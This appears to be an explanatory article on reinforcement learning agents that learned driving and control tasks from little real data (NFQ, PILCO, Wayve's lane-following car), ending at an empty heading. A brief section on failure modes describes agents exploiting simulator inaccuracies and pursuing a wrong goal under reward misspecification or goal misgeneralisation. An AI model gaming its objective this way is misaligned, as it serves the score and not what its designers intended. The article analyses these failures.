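# Reinforcement learning agents that learned driving and other control tasks from limited data, and how they fail

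## How these agents learn, and what counts as limited data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. A rule scores what the agent does, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise the scores, without being given the correct actions. Most of the well-known successes came in games and simulators, where failed attempts do no harm. Since the mid-2000s, a smaller line of work has put learning agents on real machines, and some of them learned to steer a car or to walk from minutes or hours of real experience. How much such a quick success implies about reliability in use depends on what the agent learned from and what its rewards left out.

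### A car in its lane

For a car learning to keep to its lane, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the bend ahead and the grip of the tyres. The agent receives only an *observation*, a partial and noisy reading of the state. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) gave its agent a single forward camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. The agent's *action* was to set a steering angle and a target speed. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it.

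The difference between observation and state can matter a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes a maze where the same view of a door appears in many places, each requiring a different move. The usual remedies are to give the policy the last several frames or a memory. Kendall and colleagues judged that a single observation was good enough for lane following. That is plausible for a slow car on an empty road, but much less so in traffic, where a single frame cannot show whether the van ahead is braking.

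The *reward function* gives the agent a number at each step. In the lane example the number is the car's forward speed, and an *episode* is one run, from the start until the safety driver takes the wheel. Summed over an episode, the rewards therefore amount to the distance the car covered before a human stepped in. The *return* is that sum, often with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

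Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A γ of 1 weights all rewards equally, and lower values give later rewards less weight, until at 0 only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, the agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of roughly two seconds. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, or about ten steps. The discount factor is part of the task because it affects which outcomes the agent has reason to avoid. At 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away has about half a percent of the weight of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it yet.

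### Putting a value on an action

Steering has consequences that arrive later, so the agent needs a way to compare actions by more than their immediate reward. The standard device is the *value function* Q(s, a): the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Given correct Q-values for the best possible policy, driving reduces to picking the action with the highest number. Those values obey the *Bellman equation*:

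Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The E is an average over the possible outcomes, since the same steering command does not always have the same result.

Some invented numbers show how it works. The car has drifted to the edge of its lane. Holding course earns a reward of 1 for the ground covered, after which the car crosses the line, the safety driver takes over and the episode ends. Steering back sacrifices a little progress and earns 0.8, but it leaves the car in the centre, where one more step straight ahead earns 1 before the episode ends. Work backwards with γ = 0.9. In the centre, Q(centre, straight) = 1, because nothing follows. At the edge:

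Q(edge, hold) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Q(edge, steer back) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7

Steering back has the higher discounted return, although holding course has the larger immediate reward. When γ is below 0.2, holding course has the higher return, so the best policy by this measure drives out of the lane.

An agent does not start out with these values. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, begins with guesses and corrects them after every step. Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the rule as

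Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Start every estimate at zero, set α to 0.5, and let the car try each option at the edge once, holding first. The estimate for holding rises to 0.5. The estimate for steering back rises only to 0.4, because the value of the centre was still zero at that moment. An agent that always picks the highest number will now hold course for good. If it tries steering back again, the estimate climbs to 0.825, and on the next try to 1.15, past anything that holding can ever earn.

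That is why agents have to *explore*, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse, such as a steering angle with a lower estimated value. Kiran and colleagues note that Q-learning reliably reaches the right values if the agent tries every action in every state an unlimited number of times and a table stores each value separately. A car with a camera meets neither condition. There are far too many possible images for a table, so a neural network estimates Q instead, and the guarantee no longer applies. Steering angle is also continuous, so the agent can't find the best action by checking a short list of options. Many systems therefore use an *actor-critic* method, in which one network (the critic) estimates Q and a second (the actor) learns to output the action with the highest estimated Q.

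### Models, stored experience and imitation

Q-learning is *model-free*: it estimates the value of actions directly, without learning how the car moves. A *model-based* method first learns to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action, then uses those predictions to work out a policy. This is useful for real machines because the agent can try thousands of steering commands inside its learned model without moving the car. Kendall and colleagues note that model-based methods tend to need less data but can be only as good as the model. Theory partly supports the claim that they need less data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that standard variants of Q-learning need more samples than the theoretical minimum in some settings. Whether any model-free method can reach that minimum in all settings while still using less memory than model-based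 methods is listed there as an open problem.

Agents also differ in how often they use each piece of experience. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes three arrangements. The agent can learn only from what its current policy has just done. It can keep all its experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from old attempts repeatedly while adding new ones, which lets it learn much more from a few minutes of driving. Or it can learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, without controlling the machine until training is over. Offline learning is attractive for driving because nobody has to sit in a car that steers badly while it learns. But recordings of careful drivers contain no examples of a swerve onto the verge. The network will still estimate the value of a swerve, and if that estimate is too high, the agent won't get the bad experience it needs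 to correct it during training.

*Imitation learning* can use the same recordings but ignores rewards. It trains the policy to reproduce what a human driver did in each situation, much as a program is trained to label photographs. This is quick and involves no dangerous exploration. Kendall and colleagues object that no one can collect expert examples for every situation a car may meet, and that different drivers do different things in the same situation, so the examples are inconsistent. Offline reinforcement learning can in principle do better than the drivers in its data because it can use rewards to pick out the better recorded choices, which imitation cannot do. An agent may also combine methods by first copying a human and then continuing by trial and error. A count of its trial-and-error minutes then leaves out the human driving it copied.

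### What practice costs on a real machine

*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that these algorithms usually need millions of interactions. At ten decisions a second, an agent would need nearly 28 hours of continuous driving to collect one million, and in 20 minutes it would collect only 12,000. An agent that learns in 20 minutes therefore has an easy task or outside help, and usually some of both.

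Time is the hardest limit to avoid, because a real car cannot practise faster than real time. More machines would help, but *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) points out that they also need more maintenance. Random exploration wears motors and gearboxes, which changes the machine while the agent is learning to control it. In a car, it is also dangerous. Simulators avoid these problems and make it possible to train driving policies on more traffic than any test fleet could collect. However, *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports that early policies trained in simulation exploited inaccuracies in the simulator instead of learning movements that would work on the robot.

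Agents trained in the real world also have to be reset between attempts. A person must drive a real car back to the start of the road, whereas a simulated one returns at the press of a key. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a four-legged robot had to be upright and away from the edge of its area before each new attempt. The researchers tried a scripted routine for standing up, which was slow and sometimes failed, and a detector that paused training until a person set the robot on its feet.

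In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) logged the time, total joint travel and every human intervention for each attempt by a small home-built robot arm that moved a cube into and out of a tray. In the first ten-minute session, the arm succeeded in six of 11 attempts, and the failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds in which the policies were in control. The arm was running policies copied from demonstrations and was not learning during the session, so these figures measure the time spent on attempts, not the time needed to learn. An agent that explores at random would presumably fail more often.

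Resetting a robot between attempts can hide how much its policy depends on the starting position. The same arm's policy for placing the cube succeeded on the first try when run on its own from the home position. It failed all five times when each attempt started where the previous one had ended, because every demonstration had begun from the home position. Telrandhe and Sharma fixed this by sending the arm home between attempts.

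### The data account

Ledgers of that kind are rare, and most results travel under a single number. A *data account* is a list of everything a result used:

| Entry | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Real interaction | Minutes, metres or episodes on the physical machine while it learned |
| Demonstrations | Human driving or remote control that the policy copied or started from |
| Simulated experience | Simulator runs, whether they trained the policy or only served to tune the algorithm |
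| Earlier datasets | Recordings from previous work, including those behind any network trained beforehand |
| Human resets and tuning | Repositioning, rescues, and the work of choosing rewards and settings |

A claim of "20 minutes" normally covers the first row and may leave out all the others. Kendall and colleagues, whose car learned to follow a lane in 15 minutes, had first used a simulator to find the learning rate and other settings, and a person put the car back in its lane after every episode. They report both facts, but the headline figure leaves them out. The first row can also be measured in different ways. Twenty minutes may be only the time the car was moving, or it may include computation and resets. In their later sessions, Telrandhe and Sharma stopped the clock whenever a person was helping and logged the human time separately, so ten minutes of robot time took more than ten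 minutes in total.

The account does not give a single total, because there is no natural way to convert between an hour in a simulator, an hour of recorded human driving and an hour of trial and error on a road. Telrandhe and Sharma propose combining their three costs, but the operator has to choose the weights. The account can show where the knowledge in a policy came from, and so which conditions it has had a chance to learn about. For example, fifteen minutes of driving on one quiet road provide data about only that road, whatever algorithm is used.

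### Three ways to succeed in training and fail in use

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the reward function scores highly and what its designers want. Better training does not fix it because, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out, even a perfect learner is only as good as the measure it optimises. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent still avoids every obstacle but travels to the wrong place. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. It can leave a policy incompetent, like the robot arm that could not place its cube from an unfamiliar starting position.

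The last two overlap, since a wrong goal also stays hidden until conditions change. They differ in whether the agent keeps its skill after the change. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A more accurate model should make such an agent less likely to make mistakes in new conditions, but if the agent has learned the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

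## The first fast learners: a car that steered after 20 minutes and a pole balanced within seconds

The earliest fast learners had few chances to fail in these ways, because researchers tested them on much the same task they had practised. They showed how little practice a simple control task requires. In the early 2000s, a neural network that learned Q-values one step at a time typically needed tens of thousands of attempts. Martin Riedmiller, then at the University of Osnabrück, cut that to a few hundred by storing and reusing every step, and in 2006 a car learned to steer with his method. In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen reported an agent that could swing up and balance a pole on a cart after 17.5 seconds of practice. The agent learned a model of the machine and estimated how uncertain each of the model's predictions was. Both methods have since been superseded, but later systems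 still reuse stored experience and still have to cope with errors in learned models.

### Learning from every stored step

Unlike a table of Q-values, a neural network computes all its values from the same weights, so correcting the value for one situation also changes the values for others in ways that are hard to predict. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, gives this as the main reason learning after every step was slow and unreliable. Shared weights can also help, because a network that assigns similar values to similar situations can learn about many of them from one experience.

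Neural Fitted Q Iteration, or NFQ, tries to keep the benefit without the damage. It works as follows:

1. Run the machine and store each step as a triple: the state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. Use the current network to compute a target value for every stored triple.
3. Train the network on the whole set of targets at once.
4. Return to step 2 with the new network and the same triples.

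The target for each triple is

target = c(s, a, s′) + γ · min Qₖ(s′, b)

Here c is the cost of the step, Qₖ is the network after k rounds, and the minimum is over the actions b available in the next state. This is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards, so the agent tries to minimize the total cost. A step that ends in failure gets a fixed target of 1, with no future cost added. The algorithm needs a finite list of actions because it finds the minimum by checking each one.

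The triples do not include the cost. Riedmiller has the designer specify it, so the designer can change the cost function and recompute the targets without running the machine again. For harder tasks, where random actions never reach the interesting states, the agent repeatedly runs one episode with the best policy so far, adds the new triples to the store and refits the network.

The car at the edge of its lane shows why this reduces the driving needed. Suppose the agent has held course once, steered back once and gone straight on from the centre once, and has stored all three moves. All estimates start at zero, so the targets for the first refit are just the immediate rewards: 1, 0.8 and 1. In the second refit, the target for steering back also includes the value of the centre, so it becomes 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7. If the network fits its targets exactly, the agent has all the correct values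 after three moves. With the one-step rule and a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for steering back had reached only 1.15 after the agent tried that one move three times.

Each refit carries information about consequences one step further back through the stored data. If a car leaves the road 50 steps after a bad steering command, about 50 refits will connect the two without further driving. An agent that discards each step after one use has to drive through similar situations repeatedly to make the same connection.

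Learning from less practice takes more computing time, which a reported practice time can leave out. Riedmiller's lecture slides, *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, describe a soccer robot that learned to dribble a ball. Collecting the data took two sessions of about 15 minutes, and the two rounds of learning took about three hours each.

### What the 2005 benchmarks showed

Riedmiller first tested NFQ on three standard problems in simulation. In pole balancing, the agent only has to stop a pole from falling over. In mountain car, the agent drives a car that is too weak to go straight up a hill and must first roll the other way to gain speed. In cart-pole regulation, the agent moves a cart to within 5 cm of the middle of a track and keeps it there with a pole upright on top. The times below are the number of simulated steps multiplied by the length of a step.

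| Task and result | Episodes | Steps | Equivalent real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, all 50 runs successful | 200 | about 1,200 | 2 min |
| Mountain car, average run | 71 | 2,777 | 2 min 19 s |
| Mountain car, slowest run | 243 | 10,054 | 8 min 23 s |
| Cart-pole regulation, average run | 197 | 14,440 | 4 min 49 s |
| Cart-pole regulation, slowest run | 309 | 24,132 | 8 min 3 s |

The pole-balancing agent trained its network on recordings of random pushes, which toppled the pole after about six steps each time. It never practised its own policy while learning. With 50 of these episodes, 23 of the 50 runs produced a policy that kept the pole up for the full 300 seconds in every test. With 100 episodes, 44 runs did, and with 200, all 50 did.

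Reusing data explains only part of the improvement. Riedmiller compares his result with earlier work by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr, whose Q-learning agent also replayed stored experience but needed 750 episodes to balance the pole for about 300 seconds. Their agent estimated values from fixed features chosen by its designers, whereas NFQ used a small neural network. The network's ability to generalise between situations probably explains much of the difference. For cart-pole regulation, Riedmiller's slides list over 100,000 episodes for neural networks that learned step by step and over two million for methods that stored values in a table. The set-ups differed, so these figures indicate only the scale of the gain.

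The policies also performed well. The best cart-pole policies spent an average of 133 steps outside the target region, against 402 for a linear controller that Riedmiller designed by hand. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policies because they were trained to minimize exactly those steps, while the linear controller was not designed to do so.

Tasks in which the machine must reach a goal and stay there caused a further difficulty. Reaching the goal does not end the episode, so no state has a known value to anchor the others. Every refit adds costs to most of the training targets, the network spreads the increase to neighbouring states, and all the values eventually drift towards 1. Riedmiller's usual remedy was to add invented data points from the middle of the goal region with a value of zero. This works well, but the designer must know a state where the machine can remain at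 no cost.

### The car at Stanford

In 2006, during a research stay at Sebastian Thrun's laboratory at Stanford University, Riedmiller tried the method on a real car. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, report that the car learned a steering task in less than 20 minutes of driving, without a simulator or a model of its motion.

The task was to follow a fixed path in map coordinates, of the kind that GPS provides, with no obstacles to avoid. The agent received six numbers:

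- the car's distance from the path, known as the cross-track error
- the rate at which that distance was changing
- the speed of the rear wheels
- the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the path
- a measure of how well the car's rate of turn matched the bend
- the current angle of the steering wheel

Its actions were changes to the steering-wheel angle. It did not control the accelerator or the brakes.

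A step had a cost of 0 if the car was within 5 cm of the path and the agent left the steering wheel alone. Straying more than half a metre counted as a failure and had a cost of 1, and every other step had a cost of 0.01. The agent therefore got feedback at every step, which made learning easier than feedback only at the end of a lap would have. But a step 6 cm off the path had the same cost as one 40 cm off. The steering condition was presumably meant to discourage constant small corrections, since the slides describe the task as smooth track following.

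Without discounting, 100 steps outside the 5 cm band add up to the same penalty as leaving the path altogether. Riedmiller advises designers in his slides to penalize failure more than any route that still reaches the goal, so these weights suit a car that can get back to the path quickly.

The slides describe the resulting steering as free of failures and reasonably smooth. In *Maschinelles Lernen zur Steuerungsoptimierung eines autonomen Fahrzeugs*, a German student report summarising the experiment, Nikolov adds that the car drove at up to 9 metres per second (about 32 km/h). After 16 minutes, the learned controller could drive a full lap of the test track while staying within half a metre of the path.

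Riedmiller also claims in his slides that the agent had no prior knowledge. It did learn the steering rule from scratch, but its inputs reflected prior knowledge because engineers had already converted the car's position and motion into errors relative to the path. Nikolov traces these quantities to a Stanford report on path tracking for off-road driving. The agent only had to learn how turning the wheel changes a handful of errors, which is a much smaller problem than having to find the road as well. People also provided a fall-back controller for the learning phases, and four of them rode in the car.

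Nikolov's own experiment gives an idea of how much such help can shorten practice. He applied NFQ to a one-tenth-scale model car and used a conventional path-following rule to keep it near its lane while it explored. The car learned to steer in three minutes, at speeds of 0.8 to 1.3 metres per second.

The Stanford experiment did not test obstacles, junctions or other road users, and the agent could not have responded to them. A car parked across the path would not have changed any of the agent's six inputs until the collision. The cost function did not account for them either, so a policy could drive into the parked car without penalty as long as it stayed on the path. A successful lap of the test track is also not evidence that the agent could steer on a wet surface or at 60 km/h. The experiment did show that a learner could acquire one component of driving from real data in a practical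 amount of time, which was a considerable result for 2006.

### PILCO: practising on predictions

Unlike NFQ, which is model-free, a model-based agent can predict the likely results of a policy it has never tried, but a model learned from a few seconds of data is mostly guesswork. *PILCO* (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control; Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) addresses this by attaching an error bar to each of its model's predictions and taking these into account when choosing a policy.

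The model is a *Gaussian process*, which averages over all the curves that could plausibly have produced the data, whereas ordinary curve fitting picks a single curve. It gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. The variance is small near the recorded points, where the plausible curves agree, and grows further away as they diverge.

PILCO starts with random control signals and then repeats this cycle:

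1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data so far. Its inputs are the state and the control signal, and its output is the change in the state one step later.
2. Predict what the current policy would do. Start from a bell-shaped distribution of possible starting states, compute the distribution of the next state, and feed that into the following prediction.
3. Add up the expected cost along the predicted trajectory, find out how it changes with each parameter of the policy, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is no further improvement.
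4. Run the new policy once on the real machine, record what happens and return to step 1.

In symbols, the policy's parameters θ are chosen to minimise

J(θ) = E[c(x₀)] + E[c(x₁)] + … + E[c(x_T)]

where xₜ is the predicted state after t steps and E is the average over everything that is uncertain about it. The true distribution of the next state has an awkward shape, so PILCO replaces it at every step with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of each parameter exactly from formulas, without simulating thousands of random trajectories.

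PILCO's best-known test used a real cart on a track with a pendulum hanging from it. The agent could push the cart sideways with a force of up to 10 newtons. It had to swing the pendulum up and balance it above the middle of the track, which no linear controller can do. PILCO tuned 305 policy parameters and learned the task in a handful of trials, using 17.5 seconds of interaction with the real cart. Deisenroth and Rasmussen gave it no demonstrations or equations of motion.

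They also report 60 to 90 seconds of experience for a cart with a two-link pendulum, and 20 to 30 seconds for a simulated unicycle with 12 state variables. The unicycle's total is low partly because each trial ended when it fell, which happened quickly at first. In 1,000 test runs, the learned controller kept it upright about 93% of the time. The motors were too weak to recover from some extreme starting positions.

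Deisenroth and Rasmussen found that PILCO needed at most a tenth as much interaction to learn the cart-pole task as any earlier method that had learned from scratch. The comparison includes NFQ, although Riedmiller's agent had only balanced a pole that started near upright. PILCO also had to swing the pole up, which is harder, so the difference in tasks does not explain its advantage.

### Model bias

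Learning from a model creates a problem that NFQ does not have. Many different models fit a small set of data equally well but disagree about everything outside it. If the agent treats one of them as correct, it will look for the policy that scores best under that model. That policy may be good, or it may depend on a mistake in the model, such as a region where the model wrongly predicts that a weak push will send the pendulum straight to the top. The resulting error, in which the agent optimises its behaviour for an inaccurate model instead of the real machine, is called *model bias*. A more thorough search makes this worse because it is better at finding mistakes that raise a policy's score.

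The error bars limit the damage through the cost function. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, give it as

c(x) = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the target and σ sets how quickly the cost rises. The cost is 0 at the target and approaches 1 far away. In their simulated cart-pole, σ is 0.25 metres.

An invented example with two policies illustrates the effect of uncertainty, with distance measured along a single line for simplicity. The model's mean prediction for policy A is exactly on target, but there is so little data in that region that the standard deviation is half a metre. For policy B, the mean prediction is 10 cm off target, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Based on the means alone, A has a cost of 0 and B has a cost of 0.08. Averaging over the uncertainty raises the expected cost to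 0.55 for A and 0.09 for B. PILCO would therefore choose B, while a method that used only the mean predictions would choose A, and the pendulum might then behave very differently from the prediction.

The same calculation also makes the agent explore. Suppose two predictions both have a mean one metre from the target. The one with a standard deviation of 5 cm has an expected cost of almost exactly 1, because there is almost no chance of success. The one with a standard deviation of 50 cm has an expected cost of 0.91. Early in training, when every known option is bad, the policy with the lowest expected cost tends to lead into poorly understood regions. Trying it supplies the missing data, and if the model was wrong, the next fit corrects it.

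To test how much the uncertainty contributes, Deisenroth and Rasmussen ran PILCO on a simulated cart-pole with only the Gaussian process's mean prediction and no variance. It failed to learn the task. The first random pushes had produced no data near the upright position, but the planner treated the model's predictions there as certain. Deisenroth and colleagues later found a milder version of this effect with a faster approximation that tended to underestimate the variance. It solved the simulated swing-up in about 83% of test runs, compared with about 95% for the standard version after 15 to 20 seconds of experience.

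Error bars reduce model bias but do not remove it. PILCO treats its uncertainty about the model as fresh random noise at each step, although a model that is wrong about friction will be wrong in the same direction every time. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty. The Gaussian process also assumes that similar states lead to similar changes, which suits a swinging pendulum much better than a wheel that hits a kerb. The finished policy still depends on its training data, because the model has low uncertainty only about states that the machine has visited.

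### Why neither method could simply be given a camera

The cart-pole's state consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pendulum. PILCO's computing time depends heavily on that number. According to Deisenroth and colleagues, the work for each predicted step grows in proportion to

n² · E² · D

where n is the number of recorded steps, E the number of quantities to predict and D the number of inputs. For the cart-pole, E is 4 and D is 5, including the push. A small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values. With the same amount of data, predicting every pixel would take roughly 860 million times as much work. Deisenroth and colleagues timed the method only up to 50 dimensions, and they switched to an approximation once they had collected 300 data points.

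More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because a Gaussian process of this type judges how similar two states are by comparing their numbers one by one. Tilting a camera slightly changes most of the pixels but hardly changes the car's situation, while an important difference, such as a child at the side of the road, may change only a few. The cost function has a similar weakness, because distance from a target image is a poor measure of how well a car is driving.

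NFQ could handle more inputs, but its successes also relied on engineers to reduce the problem to a few relevant numbers. Algorithms of the time were typically limited to such small state spaces, as Lange and Riedmiller (2010) observe in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*. They used an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, and applied reinforcement learning to those numbers. Later world models also predict in a compressed form, usually with neural networks instead of Gaussian processes.

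## Wayve's 2018 car, which learned to follow a lane in 15 minutes

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a company in Cambridge, trained a small electric car to follow a lane from camera images, which neither of the earlier methods could have used directly. The Stanford car of 2006 was given its distance from a mapped path. Wayve's agent had no map or GPS path, so it had to work out which way to steer from the images. Kendall and colleagues describe it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to drive a real car, where "deep" means that the agent used a neural network with several layers.

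The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seater with a camera on the front of its roof. Wayve fitted motors to work the steering and brakes, and all the training ran on a computer in the car. Ten times a second, the network received a new observation and output a steering position between −1 and 1 and a target speed. A conventional controller carried out these commands at 100 steps a second.

### How the car practised

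All the driving took place on one 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent drove until the safety driver judged that the car had left its lane and could not recover. Touching the wheel or a pedal switched off the automation and ended the episode. An episode also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The safety driver then steered the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about ten seconds, while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks.

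The driver chose the type of each episode. In a *train* episode, the computer added random noise to the agent's actions, and the agent learned from the result. In a *test* episode, the agent drove without noise and did not learn. The team continued until the test results stopped improving.

If an episode ended for reasons other than bad driving, the driver could choose *undo*, which deleted the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. Kendall and colleagues give other drivers wanting to use the road as a common example. Without this option, the agent would have learned that good steering could lead to a takeover. But deleting these episodes also removed encounters with traffic from the training data.

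### Deep deterministic policy gradients

In its simulator, Wayve tried limiting steering, a continuous action, to a few fixed positions, but the resulting policy was jerky. On the road, it used *deep deterministic policy gradients* (DDPG), an actor-critic method. Lillicrap et al. had tested DDPG on more than 20 simulated tasks, including driving a car, in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. "Deterministic" means that the actor outputs a single action for each observation instead of a set of probabilities.

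The critic estimates Q-values and learns from targets of the form

target = r + γ · (1 − d) · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the actor would choose in the next state, and d is 1 if the episode ended with this step and 0 otherwise. NFQ had to check every possible action to find the best one, whereas DDPG uses the actor's choice. Suppose the car is moving at 2.5 metres per second, so the reward is 2.5, and γ is 0.9. If the driver takes over immediately after the step, the target is 2.5. If the car drives on and the critic values the next state at 20, the target is 2.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.5.

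To train the actor, the algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate for each stored observation would change if the steering command were slightly different, then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the estimate. In a right-hand bend, for example, the estimate might rise from 14 to 16 as the command moves from 0.1 to 0.2. The update would then move the actor's output for that image towards 0.2. This avoids a search through all possible steering angles, but it also passes the critic's errors on to the actor. If the critic overrates a sharp turn, the actor will start to make it, and when the driver takes over in a later episode, the algorithm gets the data to correct the estimate.

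Like NFQ, DDPG reuses stored experience. This works even when an older version of the actor chose the actions. OpenAI's teaching page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains that the correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation for every possible step, however the agent came to take it. Sampling randomly from the replay buffer also breaks up sequences of nearly identical images. The critic's targets depend on its own estimates, so they shift as it learns. Lillicrap et al. made them more consistent by computing them with a separate copy of the network.

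Each round of learning on the car consisted of 250 updates using 64 stored steps each, or 16,000 samples. Wayve sampled steps with larger errors more often. If the critic predicted 20 just before a takeover and the target was 2.5, the error would be 17.5, and the algorithm would sample that step 35 times as often as one with an error of 0.5. New steps had top priority, so the agent learned from each at least once.

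A deterministic actor always does the same thing in the same situation, so exploration has to come from added noise. Wayve used a process in which the noise x changes gradually:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

Here εₜ is a fresh random number, σ sets its size, and θ sets how strongly the noise returns to its average μ. In the simulator, Wayve used a θ of 0.6 and a σ of 0.4. If μ is zero, a push of 0.5 to the right shrinks to 0.2 at the next step and 0.08 at the one after, ignoring the new random term. With larger and longer pushes, the agent sees more of the road's edges, but the car becomes harder for the safety driver to predict. Kendall and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between useful exploration and the safety driver's comfort.

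### Compressing the image

Wayve compared two ways of giving the agent the camera image. In the first, a small network with four convolutional layers, which detect patterns across an image, learned directly from the pixels. It learned which patterns mattered only from the reward. In the second, a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) first compressed the image into a short list of numbers.

Like the auto-encoder that Lange and Riedmiller used, a variational auto-encoder can learn from every frame without any reward. Its encoder gives each number in the code as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The decoder receives a random draw from these curves and tries to rebuild the image. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, plus a penalty for curves far from a standard bell curve. The penalty tends to make the encoder give similar codes to similar images, which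 helps the policy apply what it learned from one image to another.

In the simulator, the agent learned to follow a lane from raw pixels within ten episodes. The autoencoder helped little there but much more on the road, which Kendall and colleagues attribute to real scenes being more visually complex.

Wayve's researchers trained the autoencoder during the experiment, using five episodes of purely random driving. If each episode was as long as the distance between takeovers when the random policy was tested, the five covered only about 37 metres in total. The autoencoder therefore had very little variety to learn from.

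Compression can also lose the detail that matters most to a driver, even when the autoencoder rebuilds the image well, because squared pixel error gives a large patch of sky far more weight than a distant pedestrian. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of compression will probably not be enough alone, and suggest using the rewards and the ends of episodes to help the encoder learn what is important. By the end of 2019, Wayve (2019) was using visual features trained to identify objects, estimate depth and track motion, and described this learned representation as critical to efficient driving in the real world.

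### The results

Kendall and colleagues compared the two agents with a policy that acted at random and one that drove straight ahead at constant speed:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per intervention in test | Interventions in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
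| Learned from the compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

A car that drove straight needed help about every 23 metres (second row), so the task did require steering. Both learned policies did much better, and the one with the autoencoder drove the whole road without help. In the third row, the distance per intervention times the number of interventions comes to only 143.2 metres, compared with 250 metres for the first two policies. Perhaps the test ended when the driver took over.

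The successful agent covered an average of only 17.8 metres per training episode, less than the straight-ahead policy managed between interventions. This was probably because of exploration noise, which was absent from the test. In the simulator, the noise halved every 250 episodes. At that rate it would have fallen by only about 3% over 11 episodes, so the agent would have trained with almost the full amount.

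The car's total training distance was less than the length of the road, so at least part of the test must have been on road it had not covered in training. This is some evidence that it had learned more than a fixed sequence of steering movements, although the new part was on the same road.

The table gives the best result for each method. Kendall and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the training or how much the results varied, so the table shows that an agent can learn the task in 15 minutes but not how often it would. A lucky run could also account for some of the difference between the two learned policies, which took 11 and 35 episodes.

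### What the 15 minutes included

The data account for the successful agent is as follows:

| Entry | What Wayve used |
|---|---|
| Real interaction | 11 episodes, 195.5 m, 15 minutes |
| Demonstrations | None |
| Simulated experience | An unreported number of runs to choose the algorithm's settings |
| Earlier datasets | None; the networks started with random weights |
| Human resets and tuning | A reset after every episode, removal of unsuitable episodes, and adjustment of the noise for the real car |

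The car cannot have been driving for the full 15 minutes, because it covered 195.5 metres and would have averaged only 0.8 km/h. At 10 km/h, that distance would take 70 seconds. Eleven rounds of learning at 25 seconds each would add about four and a half minutes. The rest of the time presumably went on slower driving, test runs and waiting. Kendall and colleagues do not say whether the 11 episodes include the five random ones used for the autoencoder.

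At ten decisions a second, 70 seconds of driving gives 700 decisions, and covering the same distance at half the speed gives 1,400. Either is a tiny amount of data for a neural network that learns from images. The algorithm made up for this with more computation, sampling the stored steps many times.

Before the car went on the road, Wayve also tested training settings in its simulator, which generated country roads with random bends, surfaces, lane markings and weather. The team used these tests to choose the learning rate, the number of updates after each episode, when to end an episode and whether to use continuous steering. No simulated experience went directly into the final policy, so the agent learned to steer from real driving. But its settings had already worked on a similar task, and finding them on the car would have meant repeating the experiment many times with a person in the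 driver's seat.

### A reward that looks one second ahead

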